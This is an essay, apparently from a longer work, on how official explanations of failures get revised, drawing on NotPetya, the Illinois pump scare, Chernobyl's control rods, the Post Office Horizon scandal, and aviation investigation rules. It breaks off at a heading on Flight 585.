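On 27 June 2017, computers in Ukraine, and soon in many other countries, began showing a note demanding $300 in Bitcoin. The attack looked like *ransomware*, malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can sell the key. WannaCry, another such program, had spread around the world six weeks earlier, and the new one reused code from Petya, a 2016 ransomware program.

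The Russian security company Kaspersky published *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017) the same day. Its researchers called the event a wave of ransomware attacks, but warned that their findings were far from final. They thought the payment scheme "would work", because victims had to email the attackers to prove they had paid. They also noted reports that the email provider had already closed the account. By then the attackers had received 24 payments, worth just under $6,000.

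A ransom note is poor evidence of motive when the attacker may be lying, because anyone can copy one. Whether the data can be restored is better evidence. Criminals who want further payments need to provide a working key, but saboteurs who want to destroy data have little reason to, even though one would improve their disguise.

In ordinary ransomware, the victim sends the attackers a code containing the decryption key in a form only the attackers can read. On 28 June, Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reported that the code NotPetya displayed was random data, so the attackers could not derive a key from it. Within a day, Kaspersky had put a correction at the top of its 27 June article.

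On the same day, the security researcher Matt Suiche (2017) reached the same conclusion in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* by comparing NotPetya with the Petya of 2016. A *wiper* is malicious software meant to destroy data. The 2016 program saved the parts of the disk that it changed and could restore them, but NotPetya overwrote 18 small sections without keeping a copy. Suiche concluded that the attackers had used ransomware as "a lure to control the media narrative". Most researchers soon accepted that NotPetya was a wiper.

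Neither observation was conclusive. Suiche conceded that on most machines the overwritten sections were largely unused. A reader commenting under Kaspersky's article suggested that the attackers might keep a table matching each random code to its key. That would have required each infected computer to send them its key, and neither Kaspersky nor Suiche describes any such message. Another reader asked whether NotPetya was just badly written ransomware. Suiche had found several apparent programming errors, which are consistent with that explanation.

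Later evidence complicated the claim that nobody could recover the files. NotPetya first encrypted selected files while Windows was running and stored the protected key in a text file. It then restarted the computer and encrypted the disk's index. In July, people linked to NotPetya returned a decrypted test document to Motherboard about two hours after receiving it, so somebody held a working key for the first stage. The random code on the screen belonged to the second stage.

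Researchers could also undo much of the second stage, because the programmers had reused the same encryption sequence. The security company CrowdStrike reports in *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* that it recovered 995 of 1,000 files on a test disk, and almost all the encrypted files on most of the real disks it examined. So although paying the ransom could not restore a disk, a specialist sometimes could.

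The method of infection was probably better evidence of purpose than the encryption. By mid-April 2017, the attackers had access to the update system for M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by companies that did business in Ukraine. They spent at least ten weeks inside the Ukrainian software company that made it, then collected a few thousand dollars in a ransom scheme that relied on a single email address. This effort fits an attack on Ukraine much better than a criminal scheme, though criminals could have behaved this way. MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019), an entry in a widely used malware catalogue, now says that the attackers never meant the data to be recoverable.

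### Naming Russia

Researchers largely corrected the explanation of NotPetya's mechanism within a day, but identifying the attacker took far longer. Ukraine's security service accused Russia on 1 July. A week later, Hackett (2017) wrote in *Data Sheet* that security experts still could not agree whether Russia, vigilante hackers or somebody else was responsible.

On 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* said that the attack had posed as a criminal enterprise but was mainly meant to disrupt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered Russian military responsibility almost certain. According to DW, the White House also blamed Russia and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Australia's government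 blamed Russia too. Russia's embassy in London replied that Britain had offered no evidence, according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

The embassy was right that the British statement contained no technical evidence. It gave a conclusion and a level of confidence, so the public had to trust the agencies behind it. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, but this is weak evidence against Russian responsibility because a program that spreads automatically can easily reach its author's own country. The American authorities gave much more detail in October 2020, when they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

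Diplomacy may account for part of the 233 days. In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded in November, with high confidence, that the Russian military was behind the attack. If the report was right, the American government had this conclusion about three months before announcing it.

### An act of war in an insurance policy

A great deal of insurance money depended on who was behind NotPetya. Many property insurance policies exclude losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The exclusion would not have applied if ordinary criminals had carried out the attack, so insurers had a reason to stress Russia's role and policyholders had a reason to dispute it.

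NotPetya entered the American drug company Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office that automatically downloaded M.E.Doc updates. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and over 40,000 in all. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers Proposed* (2023). The snack company Mondelez said it had lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops.

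| | Merck | Mondelez |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed loss | More than $1.4 billion | More than $100 million |
| Lawsuit filed | August 2018, New Jersey | October 2018, Illinois |
| Ruling on the exclusion | Did not apply (December 2021, upheld May 2023) | None |
| Settlement | January 2024, terms confidential | October 2022, terms undisclosed |

The dates in Merck's case suggest how much official attribution mattered. Merck notified its insurers in July 2017, and they reserved their rights. They first expressly raised the exclusion in March 2018, the month after governments blamed Russia. In August most of them refused to pay, citing the consultancy Kroll, which thought it very likely that people working for Russia had carried out the attack. According to The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over $100m cyberhack insurance claim*, Mondelez said in court papers that its insurer, Zurich, had at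 first handled its claim in the usual way and promised an interim payment of $10 million, but later invoked the exclusion.

When Merck's case reached the appeal court, eight insurers still disputed $699,475,000 of cover. They argued that "hostile" in the policy exclusion meant any act showing ill will, provided that a government was behind it. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected this in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action. An earlier court had applied such an exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a flare from a military operation landed on it, but the judges found an attack on a supplier of accounting software, wholly outside any armed conflict, too different.

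The trial judge had also noted that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming common but had not changed the old wording to exclude them. Merck and the insurers still disagreed about who had launched the attack, but the appeal court could decide for Merck without resolving this, because it said the exclusion did not cover such an attack whether a private actor or a government was responsible. The ruling is therefore not evidence for or against Russian responsibility. The judges also declined to decide which cyberattacks might count as warlike.

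New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the Merck case, but the remaining insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim*, 2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) describes the terms as confidential. Mondelez and Zurich had settled on the day their two-week trial was due to close (Wood, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*, 2022). The settlements ended both disputes without correcting anyone's explanation of the attack, so the insurers could keep their view that NotPetya was an act of war.

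### The Illinois water pump

Once people know that attackers can disguise sabotage as ordinary failure, they may suspect sabotage when equipment simply breaks. On 8 November 2011, a little over a year after analysts worked out what Stuxnet did, a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district, which served about 2,200 customers near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the computer logs and found a login to the control system from a Russian internet address.

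Two days later the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which collects and shares security reports, circulated its diagnosis that hackers had stolen passwords from a software supplier and destroyed the pump by repeatedly switching the system on and off. Joe Weiss, a consultant on control system security, made the diagnosis public, and newspapers described what might be the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

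The login dated from June, five months before the pump failed, and the user name beside the Russian address belonged to Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the control system. Mimlitz had been on holiday in Russia when the utility phoned for help, and he had logged in from there. He told Wired that a single phone call to him would have settled the matter. On 22 November, two weeks after the pump failed, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

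The Illinois analysts never said they had Stuxnet in mind, but their account closely resembled it. They described foreign hackers turning machinery on and off through its control system until it broke. After 2010, it was reasonable to think such an attack was more likely than before. Many water systems were also poorly protected. In the same month, a hacker using the name pr0f published screenshots from the controls of a water system in South Houston, Texas, to protest against officials who played down the danger.

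It was less reasonable to blame a pump failure on a five-month-old login without asking the person whose name was on it. Suspicion of a skilled attacker is also hard to refute, because even a clean log can seem to fit an attacker who might leave no trace. The Illinois theory was easier to refute than most because it depended entirely on one login, and the person who made it could explain it.

Some who had accepted the claim kept it after the public correction. In October 2012 a United States Senate subcommittee reported that the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security had repeated the hacking story in its own report. The office stood by that report even after the department's investigators found no intrusion.

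## Chernobyl and the Post Office's Horizon software: when the investigator shares the blame

The intelligence office that stood by its claim that a water pump in Illinois had been hacked risked little more than embarrassment by retracting it. Soviet officials and the British Post Office had far more to lose. Blaming the design of the Chernobyl reactor would have implicated the ministries and institutes that had designed and approved it. The Post Office had won hundreds of convictions with figures from its accounting software, so admitting that the software made mistakes would have cast doubt on those convictions.

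In both cases, the body explaining the failure had a conflict of interest, because the true explanation would implicate it. AI developers have the same conflict when they investigate their own models. When such a body blames someone else, its verdict is weaker evidence than the same verdict from an outsider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside investigator blames the operators in 90 percent of accidents caused by operators and 20 percent of those caused by faulty equipment. Someone who starts at even odds and hears this investigator blame the operators should be 82 percent sure that they caused the accident. If the manufacturer investigates instead, and blames the operators in 99 percent of accidents caused by operators and 80 percent of those caused by its equipment, the same verdict should make the listener only 55 percent sure. If the manufacturer blames its own equipment,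 the listener can be 95 percent sure that the equipment was at fault, because the manufacturer would hardly ever blame it wrongly.

### The account given in Vienna

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps in a blackout. Plant managers first believed the reactor was intact, but that mistake lasted less than a day. The explanation that the operators had broken the rules lasted longer.

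Soviet experts presented their account of the Chernobyl accident to more than 500 specialists in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. Their leader, Valery Legasov, came from the Kurchatov Institute, which had been the scientific adviser on the reactor's design. Over the following week the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), now known as INSAG-1. The report attributes the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with features of the reactor that made the errors worse.

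INSAG did know of one dangerous feature of the reactor. Water flowing past the fuel carried off heat, but it also absorbed neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction. Steam absorbed fewer, so as more water boiled, the reaction sped up and boiled still more. The Soviet experts described this in Vienna, but they did not mention a defect in the rods that were supposed to stop the reaction.

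### Rods that sped up the reaction

Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons. At Chernobyl most rods also had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started back down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part could slow it. Engineers call this *positive scram*, where "scram" means an emergency shutdown.

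The effect was worst when few rods remained in the core. The operating rules required an immediate shutdown if the reserve fell to the equivalent of 15 rods, and during the test it fell to between six and eight. Studies after the accident found that with a reserve of seven, pressing the emergency button would add to the reaction for the first eight seconds. According to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), translated notes from a Soviet leadership meeting, the operators gave the command to stop the reactor at about 1:23:40, and it exploded about six seconds later.

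INSAG reconsidered the accident six years on. In IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, it withdrew or changed several of its charges against the operators:

| | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Forbidden | No rule forbade it |
| The fall in power to 30 megawatts before the test | Operator error | Cause unknown, perhaps a control system fault |
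| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Removed a shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Required at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| Blocking the shutdown linked to water level in the steam drums | A serious violation | Did not happen, though the operators left it on the wrong setting |
| Too few rods left in the core | A violation | A violation, more dangerous than INSAG had thought, but the operators did not know why |

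INSAG still thought the operators had made some bad decisions, above all going ahead at 200 megawatts when the plan called for at least 700. It acknowledged that nobody may ever know for certain whether the rods set off the final surge, since the slowing pumps had also let more water boil. But it held that a known defect that could have caused the accident was unacceptable whether or not it did.

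### What Soviet engineers already knew

Engineers measured the positive scram in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's reactor 4. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that the effect was extremely dangerous. The reactor's chief designer told the plants in February 1984 that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody added the limit to the operating rules. Viktor Bryukhanov, who ran Chernobyl at the time of the accident, later told the Politburo that he had not known why the rules required 15 rods and had thought the emergency button very reliable.

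By early June 1986, within weeks of the accident, the government commission investigating it had reports describing several of the reactor's design defects. On 3 July its chairman, Boris Shcherbina, told the Politburo that the staff's mistakes were the main cause, but he also described "serious flaws" in the design, including the rods' effect when they began to enter the core. Experts working for the commission had warned that an international inspection would "ostracize" the reactor. When Aleksandr Meshkov, first deputy head of the ministry responsible for the design, insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules, Mikhail Gorbachev accused him of shifting all the blame onto the operators.

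Less than eight weeks later, the Soviet papers for Vienna left out the rods. In the week after the meeting, Soviet experts told INSAG orally that the rules had forbidden running below 700 megawatts. This is also hard to explain, because on 3 July Shcherbina had described that limit as a new regulation. The experts may have failed to make clear that the rule was new, but the mistake made a gap in the rules look like a violation by the operators.

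### How the rod defect came out

The Soviet experts had given the meeting enough data for others to find what they had left out. The readings showed that just before the accident the reactor's power was concentrated at the top and bottom of the core. This made the steam effect look weaker, and some analysts could not reproduce a surge as violent as the one the Soviet experts had described. They looked for another cause, and Western researchers were apparently the first to propose the control rods in public. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in autumn 1987.

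By then a Soviet court had sentenced Bryukhanov, the chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and the deputy chief engineer Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, to ten years each. Dyatlov wrote to the head of the IAEA that year to dispute part of the technical account. After INSAG-7 was published, he disputed parts of it in an article for Nuclear Engineering International.

In 1990 the Soviet nuclear safety regulator set up a new commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who compared the reactor's design with Soviet safety rules and found many violations. The commission also noted that the authorities had announced changes to the control rods and the core less than six weeks after the explosion, which made little sense if only the staff were to blame. Shteynberg may have sympathised with the operators, since he had worked at Chernobyl and became its chief engineer after the accident. But his case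 about the rods rested on letters from 1983 and 1984 and agreed with Western calculations, so it did not depend on trusting him.

The Soviet government had the evidence by early June 1986 but took about 16 months to acknowledge the rod effect abroad. The international account changed in November 1992, six and a half years after the accident.

INSAG contributed to the delay. It admitted in 1992 that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to work out alternatives. Although INSAG had no stake in the reactor itself, its evidence came from people who did. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals, who were trying to reassure the public at home, also endorsed the emphasis on human error.

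### Shortfalls that looked like theft

Self-employed people called *sub-postmasters* run most post offices in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, they compared the cash in the branch with the amount Horizon calculated. If the branch had less, the Post Office told them to pay the difference.

Some subpostmasters could not pay the shortfall, or did not believe the figure. But to keep trading they had to confirm that the accounts were correct, so a software error could lead an honest person to commit the crime of false accounting by confirming a false figure. The Post Office employed its own investigators and brought its own prosecutions, so the supposed victim of the theft also decided what had happened and whom to charge.

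Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, could not explain a shortfall of about £36,000. A Post Office investigator wrote that there was no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged Hamilton with theft anyway. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. Because the plea resulted from a prosecution that already assumed dishonesty, it was not independent evidence that sub-postmasters were dishonest.

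About 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the cases. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of their experiences.

Horizon handled the great majority of transactions correctly, as the Post Office argued in its defence, but that does not show that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose 12,000 branches each drew up 12 accounts a year and Horizon got 999 in every 1,000 right. It would still produce 144 wrong accounts a year, and if half of them showed too little cash, there would be 72 false shortfalls. The Post Office's 700 convictions over 16 years average about 44 a year. The error rate is invented, and many of the false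 shortfalls would be small, but a system can be right nearly all the time and still cause many of the suspicious cases.

### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. This was often a formality, and in one case the courts accepted a store detective's word that the tills were working. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing the requirement, and Parliament did so in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999.

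That left an older presumption made by judges. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a court assumes the computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it no longer had to first show that Horizon worked, and a defendant who said otherwise had to produce some evidence.

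Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, the list of known faults and the records of changes that Fujitsu's engineers had made. A sub-postmaster could see that the total was wrong, but could not see these records. Defendants had to explain what might have gone wrong to obtain them, and most could not do that without the records.

Civil courts could put sub-postmasters in an even weaker position. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 and represented himself against the Post Office. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to show that the account was wrong, and concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

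### What the courts did not hear

In February 2006, months before Castleton's trial, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that a fault behind false figures at a branch in Falkirk had "been around for years". The message contradicted the idea that Horizon did not make such mistakes, though it did not prove that the same fault had affected Castleton's branch.

In autumn 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault that had affected 62 branches. They wrote in their notes that it might affect legal cases in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's figures. At about the same time, Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, was on trial over a shortfall of about £74,000. The jury did not hear about the fault and convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that the verdict might deter others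 from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

That August Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, had written a report defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions. The report is unusually direct evidence of how a conflict of interest can prevent an investigation, because Ismay gave the consequences of doubting Horizon as a reason not to investigate it.

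In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, advised it that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence against Misra, had known of faults in Horizon and failed to disclose them. The next month Clarke recorded hearing that someone had ordered staff to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems. The Post Office mostly stopped prosecuting, but it did not give Clarke's advice to the people it had convicted. Their lawyers first saw it in late 2020.

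### How the diagnosis gave way

Most of the pressure came from outside. Alan Bates, who had lost a branch in north Wales after disputing Horizon's figures, brought other sub-postmasters together. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them. After pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. The firm reported faults in Horizon in 2013, and the Post Office ended its work in 2015. That year Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that the company's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

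Bates and 554 others then sued the Post Office. The civil case gave their lawyers and experts access to Fujitsu's fault records, which individual defendants had struggled to get. After a first judgment went against it in March 2019, the Post Office asked the judge, Sir Peter Fraser, to step aside for apparent bias. Fraser refused, and Sir Peter Coulson of the Court of Appeal refused the Post Office permission to appeal. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) reports a later suggestion that Coulson had refused because of friendship with Fraser.

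In December 2019 Fraser ruled that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that Horizon had not been reliable for most of its life. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that "the earth is flat". This revision came more than six years after Clarke's advice. Days before the ruling, the Post Office had agreed to settle for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs.

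The convictions still stood. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and held that the prosecutions had been an affront to its conscience. But each person had to appeal separately, and many had died or no longer trusted the courts. By January 2024, when a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, the courts had quashed fewer than 100 convictions.

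Parliament then took the unusual step of overturning convictions itself. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law in May 2024, quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without requiring people to appeal. Ministers accepted that some people who had stolen money would benefit. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar act.

The acts did not cover everyone. The Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and had been slow to review the cases (Flinders, 2026, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*). The Post Office had also relied on Capture, an earlier accounting program, and in June 2026 it was still objecting to appeals against Capture convictions (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just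 or fair'*).

The government had set up a public inquiry in September 2020. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. Its first volume, in July 2025, covered compensation and the harm to sub-postmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists what senior executives knew, and when, among the inquiry's other themes. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* described publication of the rest as unlikely even by September. The police are waiting for the rest before recommending any criminal charges.

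### The presumption in late 2026

The presumption that helped to convict the sub-postmasters appears to still be in force. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming it, which closed that April. In September 2026 the ministry's web page still listed the call as closed, the label the government uses before it publishes a response. The government that opened the call has since left office.

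Critics disagree more about the remedy than about the problem. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rests on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission and needs urgent reform. But restoring section 69 might only bring back the formality. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the old rule and the presumption are outdated, because criminal cases now involve AI systems whose output is probabilistic. Some lawyers and computer scientists would instead require prosecutors to disclose known faults and error logs at the start.

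That remedy fits Horizon better. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions mainly because the Post Office had failed in its existing duties to investigate Horizon properly and disclose its problems. Removing the presumption alone would have left the Post Office in charge of both the prosecutions and the records, though it would have forced the Post Office to answer the question it was avoiding.

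### Could deference and poor records explain the delay?

Much of this could have happened without anyone hiding anything. Post Office managers relied on Fujitsu, lawyers relied on managers, and courts relied on expert witnesses. Fujitsu kept its fault reports in technical logs that few people at the Post Office read. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him. In 2013 the Post Office had its lawyers review past cases and sent some defendants Second Sight's findings. An outside barrister thought the review was basically sound.

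This reading fits Horizon's first decade well. It also fits the years before the Chernobyl explosion, when the designers underestimated the danger of the rods and, INSAG thought, simply forgot the limit they had proposed. Shteynberg's commission found that the designers lacked good computer models and never calculated the possible consequences.

Deference and bad filing explain why people fail to notice a pattern, but they explain less once somebody has described it in writing. Ismay's report gave a reason not to look for a pattern, and Clarke described the problem to the Post Office directly. The Soviet leadership had likewise heard about the rods before the Vienna meeting. The Soviet experts may have sincerely believed, as the commission did, that the operators were the main cause, but that does not explain leaving out a defect the commission had thought worth reporting to the Politburo.

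All of this could have happened without a single plot. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, said in a Post Office statement (2025) that many people had made harmful choices over two decades. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports Williams's finding that senior and other employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. That wording covers both people who concealed the truth and people who failed to ask, without specifying how many there were of each.

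## What made official explanations easier or harder to revise

The Post Office defended its explanation of the Horizon shortfalls for about twenty years, while Kaspersky corrected its account of NotPetya within a day. The table below compares these and other cases, from the quickest revision to the slowest. It includes one case not discussed earlier, the 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585, whose cause American investigators first left undetermined and settled ten years later.

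| Case | First diagnosis | Who held it | Contrary evidence | What broke it | Time to official revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Possible Soviet missile attack | Duty officers, as a precaution | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Officers checked the sensors directly | 6 to 8 minutes |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Missile on its way | Officer at the alert terminal, then the public | Colleagues knew it was a drill | The agency's own staff | 38 minutes |
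| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Our grid is in order | Control-room operators | Calls from a utility and two power plants | The shared line went out for good | 91 minutes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Relief valve closed | Control-room crew | Hot pipe, water in the sump | A question from outside, or a lack of other ideas | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ransomware | Kaspersky and others | The code on the screen held no key | Analysis of the program | 1 day |
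| Illinois pump, 2011 | Foreign hackers | State intelligence centre | A contractor had logged in on holiday | Federal investigators | 14 days |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Cyberattack | President of Andalusia | The grid operator's checks | Minister's statement to parliament | 16 days |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Lightning or fire in the United States | Canadian officials | Pennsylvania's nuclear plants at full power | Joint task force | 97 days |
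| Stuxnet | Bad parts or workmanship (inferred) | Natanz engineers | Sabotage code | Outside researchers | About 3 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Operators broke the rules | Soviet government and INSAG | Tests of the control rods in 1983 | Foreign analysts, then a new Soviet commission | 6½ years |
| Flight 585, 1991 | None: control fault or freak wind | US safety board | A second crash and a near-crash | Tests of the rudder valve | 10 years |
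| Horizon | Dishonest sub-postmasters | Post Office | Fujitsu's fault records | A civil lawsuit | About 20 years |

The times start at the failure, except that Stuxnet's starts at the first known sample and Horizon's at its launch. They differ partly because people had to answer different kinds of questions. NORAD's officers only had to determine whether missiles were coming, while the task force, INSAG and the judge in the Horizon case had to find a cause, which takes longer even when people try hard.

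### Evidence the holder does not control

Six features might make an official explanation easier to revise, though all of them have exceptions. The obvious one is an independent source of information. Officers used one to identify the false alarm of 1979 within minutes. FirstEnergy's operators also had one, their neighbour's readings, but they still believed their own screens, which showed no alarms. The officers in 1979 were used to checking warnings against the sensors, whereas nobody at FirstEnergy had the job of comparing callers' reports with the computer displays.

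Preserved raw records let people who distrust an explanation test it themselves, as foreign analysts did with the Soviet readings from Chernobyl. Fujitsu also preserved its fault records, but they didn't help the sub-postmasters until a court let people with a reason to look for errors see them.

### Who investigates, and how firmly they commit

An official explanation is easier to revise when the investigator has no stake in the answer. Federal investigators had no theory of their own to protect when they cleared up the Illinois pump failure. Outside investigators are less independent, though, when they depend on an insider's data. INSAG had no stake in the Chernobyl reactor, but it relied on Soviet data and endorsed the Soviet account.

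Labelling an account as provisional should make it less embarrassing to change. Kaspersky hedged its first account of NotPetya and corrected it the next day, while Harold Brown's assurance that the 1979 false alarm could not recur left no room for revision. But the Illinois analysts did not hedge, and their theory lasted only twelve days. The verdict on Flight 585 was "undetermined", which is about as provisional as a verdict can be, yet it stood for eight years because investigators lacked the evidence to replace it.

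### Reopening, and what hangs on the first label

Convicted sub-postmasters could appeal throughout, but this right to reopen their cases helped few of them while the best evidence was in the files of the organisation that had prosecuted them.

Explanations should also be easier to change when little money or liability depends on them. The clearest evidence is Rod Ismay's argument against an independent review of Horizon. But low stakes don't guarantee revision, since the intelligence office that stood by the Illinois hacking story had almost nothing to lose by dropping it.

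The features also tend to occur together, so a dozen cases are not enough to tell which of them made explanations harder to revise. The Post Office, for example, had a stake in the answer, presented the shortfalls as fact and feared the consequences of a correction. Removing any one of these might have shortened the twenty-year delay a good deal or hardly at all.

### Aviation's rules for changing its mind

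Civil aviation tries to provide all six. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first rules for investigating accidents in 1951. The current edition, *Annex 13* (2024), makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and requires any proceedings about blame or liability to be separate. Each country must have an investigating authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. It must also protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from most other uses, because people who expect their words to be used in court may stop speaking openly to investigators.

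The rules also require the investigating country to send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, unless it has already filed a fuller data report, but it may keep this confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Since November 2024, ICAO has recommended publishing a version within the same 30 days for accidents that attract wide attention, with the established facts and the investigation's progress. The country should publish a final report within twelve months if possible. Otherwise, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

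If new and significant evidence appears after an investigation has closed, the country that conducted the investigation must reopen it. Other countries involved may comment on the draft report, and investigators must either include the substance of their comments or, if those countries wish, publish the comments with the report. A reader who doubts the conclusion years later can therefore start from the objections on record.

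The air accident investigation system is weakest where a government is a suspect, because the country where a plane crashes normally runs the investigation. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. Iran first blamed a technical fault, admitted the shooting three days later, and then conducted the official investigation, as the rules allowed. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that ICAO amended the rules in March 2026 after some governments had halted investigations or handed them to other bodies. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest delegate the work to another country or invite observers. The guidance takes effect in November 2028, and countries may decline to follow it.

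### The American party system

In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident. Its staff do not know each aircraft as well as the people who built it, so it formally designates organisations such as the manufacturer, airline and pilots' union as *parties* to the investigation. They contribute engineers and documents. Under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), they may also propose findings and a probable cause, but only the board decides what to adopt. Their representatives need the chief investigator's approval before releasing information.

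The US National Transportation Safety Board lets companies help investigate their own accidents. Self-investigation failed badly at the Post Office, but in the board's investigations several parties with opposing interests see the same evidence, access that no sub-postmaster on trial had. AVweb's *USAir 427* reports that after a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, the pilots' union argued that a jammed valve had moved the rudder against the crew's wishes. Boeing replied that a theory could become the probable cause only with "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence. The union would have suffered if the board had blamed the pilots, and Boeing if it had blamed the valve, so each had a motive to expose gaps in the other's case.

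The NTSB's rules make its findings easy to reopen, at least in principle. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigation to remain open* (2015), the board "never officially closes an investigation", and anyone interested may submit new evidence. Parties and others with a direct interest can also petition the board to change a finding if they have new evidence or can show that it made a mistake. Some petitions succeed. JD Supra's *NTSB Petitions for Reconsideration* describes how the board changed both its findings and the probable cause for the November 2018 crash of a Cessna Citation in Indiana.

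Federal law also bars lawyers from using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board can revise a report without undermining a jury's verdict. Manufacturers still care a great deal what the board says, because lawyers, regulators and customers read its reports.

### Flight 585

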